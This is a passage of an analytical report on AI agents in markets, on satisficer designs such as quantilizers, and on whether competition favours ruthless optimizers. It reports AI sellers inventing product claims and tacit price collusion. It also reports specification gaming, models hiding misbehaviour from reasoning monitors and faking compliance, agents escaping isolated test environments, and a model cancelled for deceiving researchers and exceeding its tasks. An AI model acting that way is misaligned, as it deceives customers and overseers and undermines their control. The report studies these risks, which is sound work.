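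In one version, buyers could only rate the sellers. In the other, sellers could also offer a warrant, an $8 deposit that goes to the buyer if the product isn't as advertised. A buyer pays $1 to challenge a seller. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a lie with a warrant earns

6 − 8*p*,

which is less than the honest $4 once *p* is above 1/4.

Deceptive sales fell from 13% of the total with ratings alone to 3% with warrants, while the sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625. The ratings had little chance of working because buyers bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's rating.

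The sellers were also far from maximizing their earnings. Each had $18 a round to spend on production, enough to earn $54 by selling nine low-quality products as high-quality or $16 by selling four high-quality products honestly. Sellers averaged about $12 with ratings alone and $16 with warrants. Warrants were optional, so a maximizer would have offered none and lied about every product in both versions. Lei and colleagues show theoretically that deposits can restrain such a seller only if buyers refuse products advertised as high-quality without a deposit.

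They then posted bad news in a chat channel for sellers. The table shows the average number of deceptive sales in a ten-round run.

| News in the sellers' chat | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants had the least effect during the supposed price war, and Lei and colleagues infer that warrants are most vulnerable when pressure squeezes profit margins. But the message changed neither prices nor costs, so no margin shrank. The figure of 8.0 is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 7.8 across only five runs.

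It isn't clear that pressure increased deception. Every market with bad news had fewer deceptive sales than the same kind of market without it, perhaps because sellers in the bad-news markets could also talk to each other. Testing a market with a chat channel but no bad news would separate the effect of chat from the effect of bad news.

### Penalties when nobody can check the truth

Warrants work only if the buyer can prove that a claim was false. Often no one can, as when a seller calls a shirt organic. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for such cases that relies only on complaints, some of which are mistaken.

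In the first test, four models wrote product listings under orders to win at all costs, along with one of six honesty instructions. The models invented 43% to 93% of the attributes they added, compared with 82% to 99% without an honesty instruction. Only a warning about lost reputation reduced invention much, and it did so in just two of the models.

The simplest penalty cuts a seller's rating in proportion to complaints, but that also punishes honest sellers for mistaken complaints. Yang and colleagues instead use

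penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here *D* is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share the platform forgives, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. In this market, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and τ is 7.5%, so an honest seller usually loses nothing.

The middle term penalizes trusted sellers more harshly. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with no reputation. The penalty is harsher because Yang and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less, so a given lie produces fewer complaints.

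Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. Buyers were safer because sellers with poor ratings sold less. But the penalty alone hardly changed how much the agents lied.

Lying fell only when a program responded to a drop in a seller's rating by adding a note with an instruction to reconsider whatever might have hurt the seller's reputation and sales. The note didn't mention honesty. When the agents kept it in memory, invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A general note that was added at the same moments but didn't mention reputation or penalties had almost no effect.

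A platform may not be able to add notes to agents that belong to other companies, but those companies would have a reason to do it themselves if lies were reducing their sales.

A perfectly calculating liar could avoid any penalty by keeping complaints just below 7.5%. Yang and colleagues estimate the remaining harm to consumers at only about 2%. When they told models to try this, the models lied far too much and lost their reputations, but a more capable optimizer might succeed. The method fails if misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones.

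### High prices without a cartel

Suppose two hardware shops each buy shovels for $10 and sell them for $20. They may have agreed on the price, openly or tacitly, or each may simply double the wholesale cost. Customers pay the same either way. But a cartel holds together only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others. If one shop cuts its price to $18, a shop enforcing a cartel will retaliate, while a shop that always doubles the cost will keep charging $20.

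To test whether AI sellers punish price cuts, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a simulated market in the middle of a run, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare its rival's behavior in the two markets. A rival that only maximizes its current profit also lowers its price, by roughly 30% to 44% of the cut, so a response no larger than that isn't evidence of punishment. In an enforced cartel, the cut must also lose money for the seller that made it.

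They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to earn profit against different rivals, then paired it with a copy of itself.

| Rival in training | Price when paired with its copy | Response to a 10% cut | Runs with an enforced cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Near the competitive price | None | None |
| Copies the model's last price | About twice the cost | None | 0 of 3 |
| Often undercuts the model | About twice the cost | Matches the cut | 4 of 9 |

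The last two rows are hard to tell apart by profits alone, which were 1.50 and 1.49 times the competitive level in the main runs Tran and Yu compare. A model trained against the price-copier learned that cutting prices doesn't pay, but it never learned to punish a cut. Even the enforced cartels were weak, since a seller could still gain by cutting its price by up to 5%.

The model also missed that a temporary price war would have earned it more than matching each cut by the rival that kept undercutting it. In each run, it responded to about 40,000 cuts but tried a price war only 5 to 23 times, too few to learn from. Training on profit therefore didn't make the model maximize profit, because it learned only from actions it already tended to try.

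Models without this training rarely punished price cuts. Of nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 did, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Many of the others seemed to rely on rules of thumb. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which changes only the units, most of the models changed their prices relative to the competitive level. Some models wrote about price wars but never started one, so their written reasoning isn't good evidence of a cartel either.

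Whether sellers enforce the high price matters to regulators. If nobody does, a new seller can undercut it and keep the customers it wins. If rivals match every cut, a new seller gains much less, and regulators may need to stop competing firms from using copies of the same model. The cartels on Vending-Bench were easier to recognize because the agents negotiated them by email.

### Which market rules made a difference?

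Instructions to be honest did little in markets where lies attracted buyers and nobody checked the sellers' claims. Ratings didn't help where every product sold anyway. Fines for wrong answers improved the results. Deposits that buyers could claim also helped, but they worked on sellers who were already passing up most of the profit from lying.

Agents don't need to understand a penalty when competition works by selection. Fines raised accuracy to 94% among agents that had never heard of them, because the careless ones went bankrupt. But to learn from a penalty, an agent that stays in the market has to notice its losses and connect them with what it did. Sellers who invented product claims rarely managed this without a note.

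## Can an AI be built to satisfice, and would it stay that way?

Deposits and fines change what an agent earns. A designer could instead build an agent that doesn't try to maximize its objective.

The main reason to want a satisficing AI is Goodhart's law, under which a measure such as a bank's leverage ratio becomes less reliable once it is a target. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so designers give an AI a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists cases where the proxy failed. One program, trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, steered in a small circle to keep hitting the same boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures selected for speed evolved large legs and fell over.

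### The over-optimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known measurement of this effect. In the experiment, a language model wrote *n* answers to the same request, and a second model, the proxy, selected the one it scored highest. A larger *n* means stronger optimization for the proxy's score. Because human ratings are expensive, a larger model supplied the "true" scores in place of people, and the proxy was trained on that model's judgments.

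As *n* grew, the true score rose and then fell, following the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have drifted from those the model would normally write (*d*² is the KL divergence). α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the damage grows. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

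| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Drift (*d*) | True score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | **1.00** |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself by rewarding high-scoring answers, they found a similar curve, R = d(α − β ln d). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning curve to training methods that use no separate proxy model.

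The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy's errors were independent, bell-shaped noise, the top-scoring answer would on average be worse than its score indicated, but still better than a lower-scoring answer. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other shape or the proxy goes wrong in another way.

The newest follow-up, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relates the right amount of pushing to the data behind the proxy. Say the proxy has learned from M relevant comparisons between answers, the true scores have a standard deviation of σ, and the designer allows a drift of K = d². The gain is then at most roughly

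σ√(2 × min{K, ln M}).

Once K passes ln M, further optimization can't raise this ceiling, and more data raises it slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 22%. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy about as well.

In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, optimizing a proxy past the limit is useless but not harmful, provided the proxy is the best possible estimate from its data. Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse aims to produce such an estimate. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore depends on the proxy being a worse estimate than this, as real proxies are.

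The damage could be much worse than a poor answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, describes such a catastrophe as undoing benefits of past human activity.

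Under their conditions, an incompetent agent is harmless. For example, a coding agent that acted at random on an electricity grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted. An agent with the right amount of capability is useful, like an *n* of 148 in the table, but one that is very good at maximizing the wrong thing is dangerous.

### Quantilizers

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that stops short of maximizing, which she called a quantilizer. It works like this:

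1. Start from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted person would take each possible action.
2. Rank the actions by their estimated value.
3. Keep the best ones, until together they make up a fraction *q* of the base probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

When *q* is 1, the agent imitates the person. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions the person might take.

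The design comes with a guarantee that is short enough to derive. Write γ(*a*) for the base probability of action *a*. The kept actions have a total probability of *q*, so the agent divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. Everything else gets zero. Its probability of taking any action, Q(*a*), therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm the action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

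expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base.

If the person's actions have an expected harm of 0.001 and *q* is 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most 0.01, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose an AI runs the hardware shop's advertising and can choose from 1,000 campaigns. A human manager would be equally likely to run any of them. Their estimated profits are $1, $2 and so on up to $1,000. The campaign with the highest estimate is a fraud that would ruin the shop, but the estimate doesn't reflect this.

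| Agent | Average estimated profit | Chance of running the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the manager (*q* = 1) | $500.50 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | $950.50 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | $995.50 | 10% |
| Maximizer | $1,000 | 100% |

At *q* = 0.1, the agent gives up about $50 of estimated profit and cuts the chance of ruin from certainty to 1%. But the loss can be far larger, because the same inequality also limits the probability of good actions. If a human manager has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of a brilliant strategy, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 100,000. A quantilizer is therefore poorly suited to finding a cure that hardly any human would think of.

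Picking the best of *n* answers has a similar guarantee. An answer can't be picked unless it is among the *n*, so its chance of being picked is at most *n* times its base probability. The best of ten has the same bound as a 0.1-quantilizer, but at *n* = 60,000 the bound offers little protection because it allows up to 60,000 times the base model's harm.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound depends on the base distribution. If one in ten of the manager's campaigns were fraudulent, the bound for *q* = 0.1 would be 100%.

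Repeated choices also weaken the bound. If a fraud takes three steps, and the manager would take each step one time in ten, she would complete it by chance once in 1,000 tries. But a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one step at a time will complete the fraud every time if each step ranks in the top tenth at its stage. Ranking whole plans would restore the bound, but an agent that works for months would then have to compare months-long plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

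Carey found a subtler gap in the proof, which counts the harms a proxy misses but not the benefits. Suppose the proxy overlooks $100 of good from each of 90% of the manager's actions, such as pleasing a customer, and $900 of harm from each of the other 10%. These effects average to zero, so the manager looks safe. But if the harmful actions rank highest on the proxy, a 0.1-quantilizer always picks one of them and loses $900. The guarantee therefore needs a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action.

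Carey also tested quantilizers on three video-game and simulated-robot tasks with flawed proxies. The quantilizers beat an optimizer in all three, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the robot task, and only with *q* at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, even in the pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Most of the improvement over the optimizer therefore came from copying people.

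It is also unclear how to make a powerful model behave this way. According to a comment in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, training a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Aiming for a range

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig argues in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* that no powerful AI should optimize anything, because nobody can define human welfare precisely enough. He instead proposes an aspiration-based agent, which aims for a result within a set range.

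In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and a colleague (2024) work out how such an agent can plan. A task might be to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. The agent needs no exchange rate between fruit and money, because the range of acceptable outcomes already includes the trade-off.

The hard part is passing the range from one step to the next, which is easiest to see with a single quantity. Suppose the shop's AI should bring in $600 on average over a weekend. It considers an action after which it could earn anything from $0 to $1,000 on average, depending on how it continues, so its target lies 60% of the way up. If Saturday is busy, the range becomes $0 to $1,400, and the agent again aims 60% of the way up, at $840. If Saturday is quiet, the range becomes $0 to $600, and it aims at $360. If both kinds of Saturday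 are equally likely, these targets average $600, as instructed.

When an action's expected result is above or below the agent's target, the agent chooses randomly between that action and one whose expected result is on the other side of the target. Suppose the target is $1,000, and one sale brings in $1,400 on average and another $800. Choosing the larger sale with a probability of one-third gives an average of (1/3 × $1,400) + (2/3 × $800) = $1,000.

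There are usually many ways to hit the range, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest that it avoid situations where it could cause disorder in its surroundings if it malfunctioned, and that it stay close to what people normally do. They advise against maximizing these criteria too, and would use them only to make some actions more likely than others.

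The guarantee covers only averages. A gamble with a one-in-ten chance of $10,000 also brings in $1,000 on average, so a designer who dislikes gambles must also require low variance. The method also requires the agent to know the probability of every consequence. A shop facing Knightian uncertainty can't supply those probabilities, though Dima and colleagues think a learning agent could estimate some of what it needs.

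### Would it turn itself into a maximizer?

The best-known objection to satisficers comes from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), he argues that a maximizer of U, the quantity the agent values, will on average achieve at least as much U as a satisficer would. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code or write a new program can therefore reach its target easily by creating a maximizer.

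A reader illustrates this with Sally, who is content with any option worth at least 9 paperclips on average. She enters a game show where a coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes through to the next round. In that round she is offered 9, and if she declines, she gets 10. As a satisficer, she will take the 9, so her expected winnings at the start are (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her standard. A maximizer would decline the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can meet her standard only by becoming a maximizer.

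Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. She would plan to decline the 9, which in this game is what a maximizer would do.

Armstrong's inequality is weaker than it looks because he excludes cases where others penalize an agent for being a maximizer, and the quarries suggest that such cases aren't rare. In the quarries, an owner did better with a manager who overvalued output than with one who maximized profit.

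Even where the inequality holds, a satisficer may not want to become a maximizer. If Sally could already expect 9 paperclips, staying as she is and becoming a maximizer would both be good enough, so she would have no reason to prefer either. Armstrong is still right that she would have no reason to refuse the change, and a designer can't rely on an agent that is indifferent between a harmless option and a dangerous one.

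An agent that wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11 will avoid creating a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the upper limit. Armstrong replies that this agent is still a maximizer, but with a bounded utility function. He also warns of a practical danger that matters more than the label: an agent with a bounded goal may keep recounting its paperclips to become ever more certain that it has succeeded. Heitzig's answer is to set the required probability of success well below 100%.

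Quantilizers have a different defense, because their bound covers every action, including building a maximizer. If the trusted person would build one once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer will build one at most once in 100,000. But a quantilizer that makes 100,000 decisions a day could still build as many as one a day on average.

One of Heitzig's critics objects that any highly competent agent whose goals conflict with ours is dangerous, whether or not it maximizes. Heitzig replies that people might survive an agent that turned 10% of the world into paperclips, but not one that turned all of it into paperclips. He grants that giving up optimization isn't enough for safety, and he also wants to keep any agent, human or artificial, from gaining too much power.

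### Does consistency force an agent to maximize?

Another argument, common in AI safety, would rule out stable non-maximizers. An agent whose choices can't be described as maximizing expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values, as with the money pump. A sufficiently advanced agent won't do that, so it will be a maximizer.

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no one has proved the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows which preferences amount to maximizing expected utility, but it doesn't address exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern wasteful choices, but it assumes that the agent can compare all its options.

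Thornley attacks this assumption, which is called completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

Her preferences allow a trader to exploit her, but they don't require her to make the trades that would leave her worse off. She could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason, ending up a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes a simple policy to prevent this, under which she never chooses anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After the first swap, she has turned down the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone. The policy protects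 her against every money pump of this kind, and if she knows which trades are coming and her firm preferences aren't circular, it never makes her act against them.

Defenders reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the theorems still connect avoiding waste with some kind of consistency. The second point is fair, since competition may well remove agents with circular preferences. But an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself, so the threat of exploitation doesn't force every capable agent to maximize expected utility. Thornley's argument doesn't establish whether training will produce agents with such gaps.

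Even if consistency forced agents to maximize something, we could infer little about how hard they would pursue it. An agent that values every result in a range at 1 and everything else at 0 is consistent. Heitzig adds that one can describe any fixed program as a maximizer by inventing a function that equals 1 when the program does what it does and 0 otherwise. An agent that always charges 50% over cost "maximizes" such a function. To conclude that a consistent agent will relentlessly pursue money or power, we need a further premise about what it values.

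### Models trained to have a character

Today's leading language models follow none of these designs. A model first learns to imitate human text. Its developers then reward answers that people prefer, or that fit a written statement of how the model should behave, often called a constitution. They also reward success at tasks such as writing working code. They aim to produce an assistant with a steady character that keeps certain norms. Of the agents in this report, such an assistant is most like the norm-bound shopkeeper.

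Marklund and colleagues' theorem is about an agent that fully maximizes a fixed proxy and knows its environment well. They hold that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial training produces, including one based on a constitution. Such a reward is a proxy, and training does optimize for it, but this doesn't guarantee the kind of agent the theorem describes. Tran and Yu's small pricing model, for example, was trained on profit but never learned to maximize it. Developers can also limit the optimization by stopping early or penalizing drift from the original model, although in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did no more than stopping early would have done.

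A trained norm can hold even when the instructions encourage breaking it, as GPT-6 Astra's honesty did on Vending-Bench. But nobody can quantify this kind of honesty with a number like 1/*q*, and peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that good conduct can depend on whether a model thinks it is being tested.

A worry like Armstrong's also applies to honesty norms. A model could tell no lies itself but hire a less scrupulous agent to bargain with suppliers. Its norm protects the suppliers only if it also covers what the model gets others to do.

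## Must the AI systems that win economically be relentless optimizers?

An AI that has learned to follow norms still needs customers. If a rival without those norms earns more, businesses may switch to it, and the rival's developer will have more money to build the next version. Some writers conclude that competition will fill the economy with AIs that do whatever pays. Others think that honest AIs can compete, and there is even an argument that single-minded maximizers would lose.

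### Three arguments for yes

In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, set out his argument before replying to it. It has three premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble the old ones they build on, and some spread more than others.
2. Anything that meets these conditions undergoes natural selection.
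3. Natural selection usually favors selfish agents, which survive and spread at others' expense.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Whether his argument succeeds depends mainly on its third premise, because his critics largely accept the other two. The inequality about permitted prices gives that premise some support, since an AI that will break the law when nobody is watching has every option a law-abiding AI has, plus some illegal ones.

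Hendrycks's argument is about whose interests AIs will serve rather than how hard they will optimize, so even if all three premises are true, the winners needn't be maximizers. A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest without calculating anything, and the agents that survived in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market followed inherited instructions.

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the strategy-stealing assumption, which he credits to Paul Christiano, rather than from evolution. Under this assumption, an agent with good values can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources, and differ only in how it spends them. For example, two owners can run identical hardware shops even if one is saving for a yacht and the other for a hospital.

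The assumption that agents can copy their rivals' strategies fails when an agent also cares about how it gets its resources. An AI that won't lie or steal can't copy a rival that does, and an AI that has to protect vulnerable people must spend resources on this that its rival can use elsewhere. Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximizer would think this wasteful and could agree with its rivals not to do it, but nobody can make that deal with a locust, because it wants to burn resources.

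Carlsmith's argument holds only if restraint loses an agent more than it gains, and the losses add up over time. He admits that his hypothetical locust is slightly unfair, since he can invent whichever rival would win, and real competition may never produce such a rival. The locust would also beat the paperclip maximizer, so on this argument any goal other than growth is a handicap.

The third argument is a reader's reply to *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), in which the researcher Richard Ngo proposes giving AIs virtues such as honesty and integrity. The reader objects that an AI committed to playing fair "is not well-positioned to win" against one that will do whatever it takes. This assumes that doing whatever it takes often means playing unfairly, but it doesn't where cheats are likely to get caught and lose more than they gain.

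### Who decides which AIs get copied?

Boudry and Friederich dispute Hendrycks's third premise. Dogs also meet the conditions for natural selection, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people decide which dogs reproduce. People also decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they can reject those that seem deceitful or power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich add that ruthless competition between companies isn't blind selection, because engineers and buyers can foresee some of the results of their choices.

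Their argument depends on people controlling which AIs get copied. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. They also warn that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe, since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AIs. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry notes that AIs could also come to preserve themselves for another reason, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry thinks this reasoning rests on contested assumptions about the link between intelligence and motivation.

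*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends the domestication argument, arguing that AIs should become submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering because people select them for being useful. But an AI can please users without serving their interests. When El and Zou trained models on customers' choices, the models became better at selling, and in most of the tests they also made more false claims.

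An AI might also only pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have a reason to pretend only if it were already somewhat selfish, and that selfishness would then have to build up over many generations without its designers stopping it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how pretense could spread. In one example, complying with human wishes cuts an AI's growth by 10%, faking compliance by 15%, and escaping human evaluation by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the AIs they examine, and AIs that fake compliance or escape evaluation avoid penalties altogether. The table shows each type's growth relative to an AI that faces none of these reductions or penalties.

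| Penalty for AIs judged to be misbehaving | Ignores human wishes | Complies | Fakes compliance | Escapes evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 70% | 0.370 | 0.837 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

With a small penalty, ignoring people pays best. With a very large one, faking does, because compliant AIs sometimes get punished by mistake and fakers never do. Compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. The upper limit comes from setting the growth of compliant AIs equal to that of fakers:

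0.9 × (1 − 0.1π) = 0.85, which gives π ≈ 0.56.

If evaluators made half as many mistakes, this limit would rise above 100%, so no penalty would be too harsh. But if faking were as easy as complying, compliance would not be the best strategy under any penalty. The numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that fakers never get caught is a strong one. Still, there is some evidence that penalties can teach concealment. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers penalized models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under enough pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of giving it up.

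*Alignment by Socialization* also describes an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that put about 1,200 AI agents in isolated computing environments. About 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. This makes it less safe to assume that humans will stay in control, although breaking out of a test isn't the same as reproducing without permission.

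### What trust is worth

Ngo thinks virtues help agents work together. A group of honest agents can trust each other instead of fighting, and each then has more reason to stay honest. This suggests an economic argument for honest AI, because agents that distrust each other lose resources to conflict.

Suppose a wholesaler spends $300 checking each order from an AI buyer it doesn't trust. If a hardware shop's AI places 40 orders a year, being trusted saves $12,000 a year, which the shop and the wholesaler can share. But if the wholesaler can't tell an honest AI from one that only claims to be honest, it will check both, and the honest one saves nothing. The argument therefore depends on whether others can recognize honesty.

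An AI's claims of integrity may be worth as little as a company's. Unlike a person, though, an AI model can have thousands of copies working at once, so a thorough test of one copy is evidence about the rest. That helps less if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Another of Ngo's readers suggests checking for honesty through interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

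A maximizer can also benefit from trust, by being honest for as long as honesty is profitable. The norm-bound AI does better only if its partners expect a situation to arise in which the maximizer would cheat them, and can tell the two AIs apart. It then gains as the quarry with binding contracts does, because others know that it won't recalculate whether to keep its word.

Honest AIs may also have to avoid dealing with cheats. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models populations of AI agents whose constitutions determine how they weigh others' interests when they trade and expand. In this model, simple altruism and enforcement that stops after a fixed number of levels are both unstable, but a recursive form of enforcement is stable. An AI that followed this norm might refuse to trade with cheats, with anyone who trades with cheats, and so on.

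### Promoting honesty honestly

Peli Grietzer gives a different reason why norms might last. In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, he argues that rational people take part in practices instead of pursuing final goals. A mathematician, for example, advances mathematics by doing good mathematics, not by bribing journal editors. He sums this up as "promote x x-ingly". An honest agent, for example, tries to spread honesty, but only by honest means.

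Grietzer argues that such agents can be stable even though training and selection constantly push on their values. Values can withstand this pressure if acting on them tends to produce more of the same values. His argument depends on virtues like honesty working this way, so that in ordinary circumstances acting honestly is about as good a way to spread honesty as any other. He calls this the material efficacy condition. He contrasts it with a government that promotes democracy through a secret police force and raises the force's budget whenever it reports finding an enemy of democracy. The police may gradually take over the policy they were meant to serve.

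Grietzer also suggests a decision rule that adds a score for how honest an action is to a score for how much honesty it will lead to later. Both scores have a ceiling, and the second ceiling is lower. If the ceilings are 10 and 3, a lie that lowers the first score by 5 is never worth telling, however much honesty it would lead to, but a small evasion that lowers it by 1 might be. An agent that follows this rule maximizes a sum, but it isn't a relentless optimizer, because neither score can grow without limit.

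The material efficacy condition compares honesty with other ways of promoting honesty, not with other ways of making money, so an honest AI could meet it and still go out of business. An appendix to Grietzer's essay comes closer to the economic question by requiring that an agent can always become more capable without becoming less virtuous. In his example, the most effective engineering manager may be ruthless, but a nice one can keep improving because so many effective techniques are compatible with being nice. The same is plausible for AI agents while they can still find much more profit honestly, as they can on Vending-Bench.

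### Why single-minded maximizers might lose

An agent with a fixed goal has to make sure that its successors share that goal. Carlsmith counts this as a possible handicap for good values, since agents that don't care what their successors want can skip this work. But the handicap is at least as great for a paperclip maximizer, which can't tolerate any drift in its goal.

If checking that each new version still aims to make paperclips slows an AI's growth even slightly, its share of the economy will keep shrinking, like that of the shop that earned 8% while its rival earned 10%. This argument holds only if checking keeps slowing growth. Software can be copied exactly with little effort, so checking slows an AI mainly when it designs a better successor.

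Even if the argument is right, it gives little reassurance, because the winners would be agents that are happy with any powerful descendant. Such agents are more like Carlsmith's locusts than honest shopkeepers.

### Performance, cost and date

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes how well a system does its tasks, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it is ready. Both sides of the debate tend to treat these as a single contest, but following a norm can put a system at a greater disadvantage in one than in another.

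| Norm | Effect on performance | Effect on cost | Effect on date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lie to suppliers | Sometimes a worse price | Almost none | Some extra training time |
| Monitor AI agents for misconduct | Little | High | Little |
| Release nothing that fails alignment tests | None, or a safer product | The cost of more training | Weeks or months |

The second row has a real example. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* notes that OpenAI monitors its models broadly for misalignment, including inside the company, which OpenAI says takes a substantial amount of computing.

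The type of race determines which norm is most dangerous to keep. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI to reach a certain level improves itself so quickly that its owners gain a decisive lead. A project that finishes 100 days later loses even if its system is twice as capable and costs half as much. In another, AI takes over the economy gradually over several decades, so the release date hardly matters, but small differences in performance and cost have time to add up.

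Kokotajlo thinks cutting ethical corners may bring small gains, which would matter only if competition on cost and performance were extremely intense. He hopes for a moderate race over how soon AI systems are built, because a very fast race would leave no time to align them and a very slow one would give ruthless designs plenty of time to displace the others.

### Model, firm, developer or state?

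Selection can act at several levels at once and needn't favor the same behavior at each. A hardware shop will replace an AI that cheats the shop, but it may keep one that cheats suppliers on the shop's behalf. Firms therefore favor AIs that are loyal to their users, whether or not they are honest with anyone else. A developer that sells to thousands of firms has more to lose from a scandal, so it has more reason to care how its model treats outsiders.

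States also help select which AI systems win economically. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that on September 3 the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model. A developer under such a ban loses a large customer, no matter how profitable the model would be for that customer.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day, at first only to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections as a result.

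OpenAI gave up more later that month, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October, and that people expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

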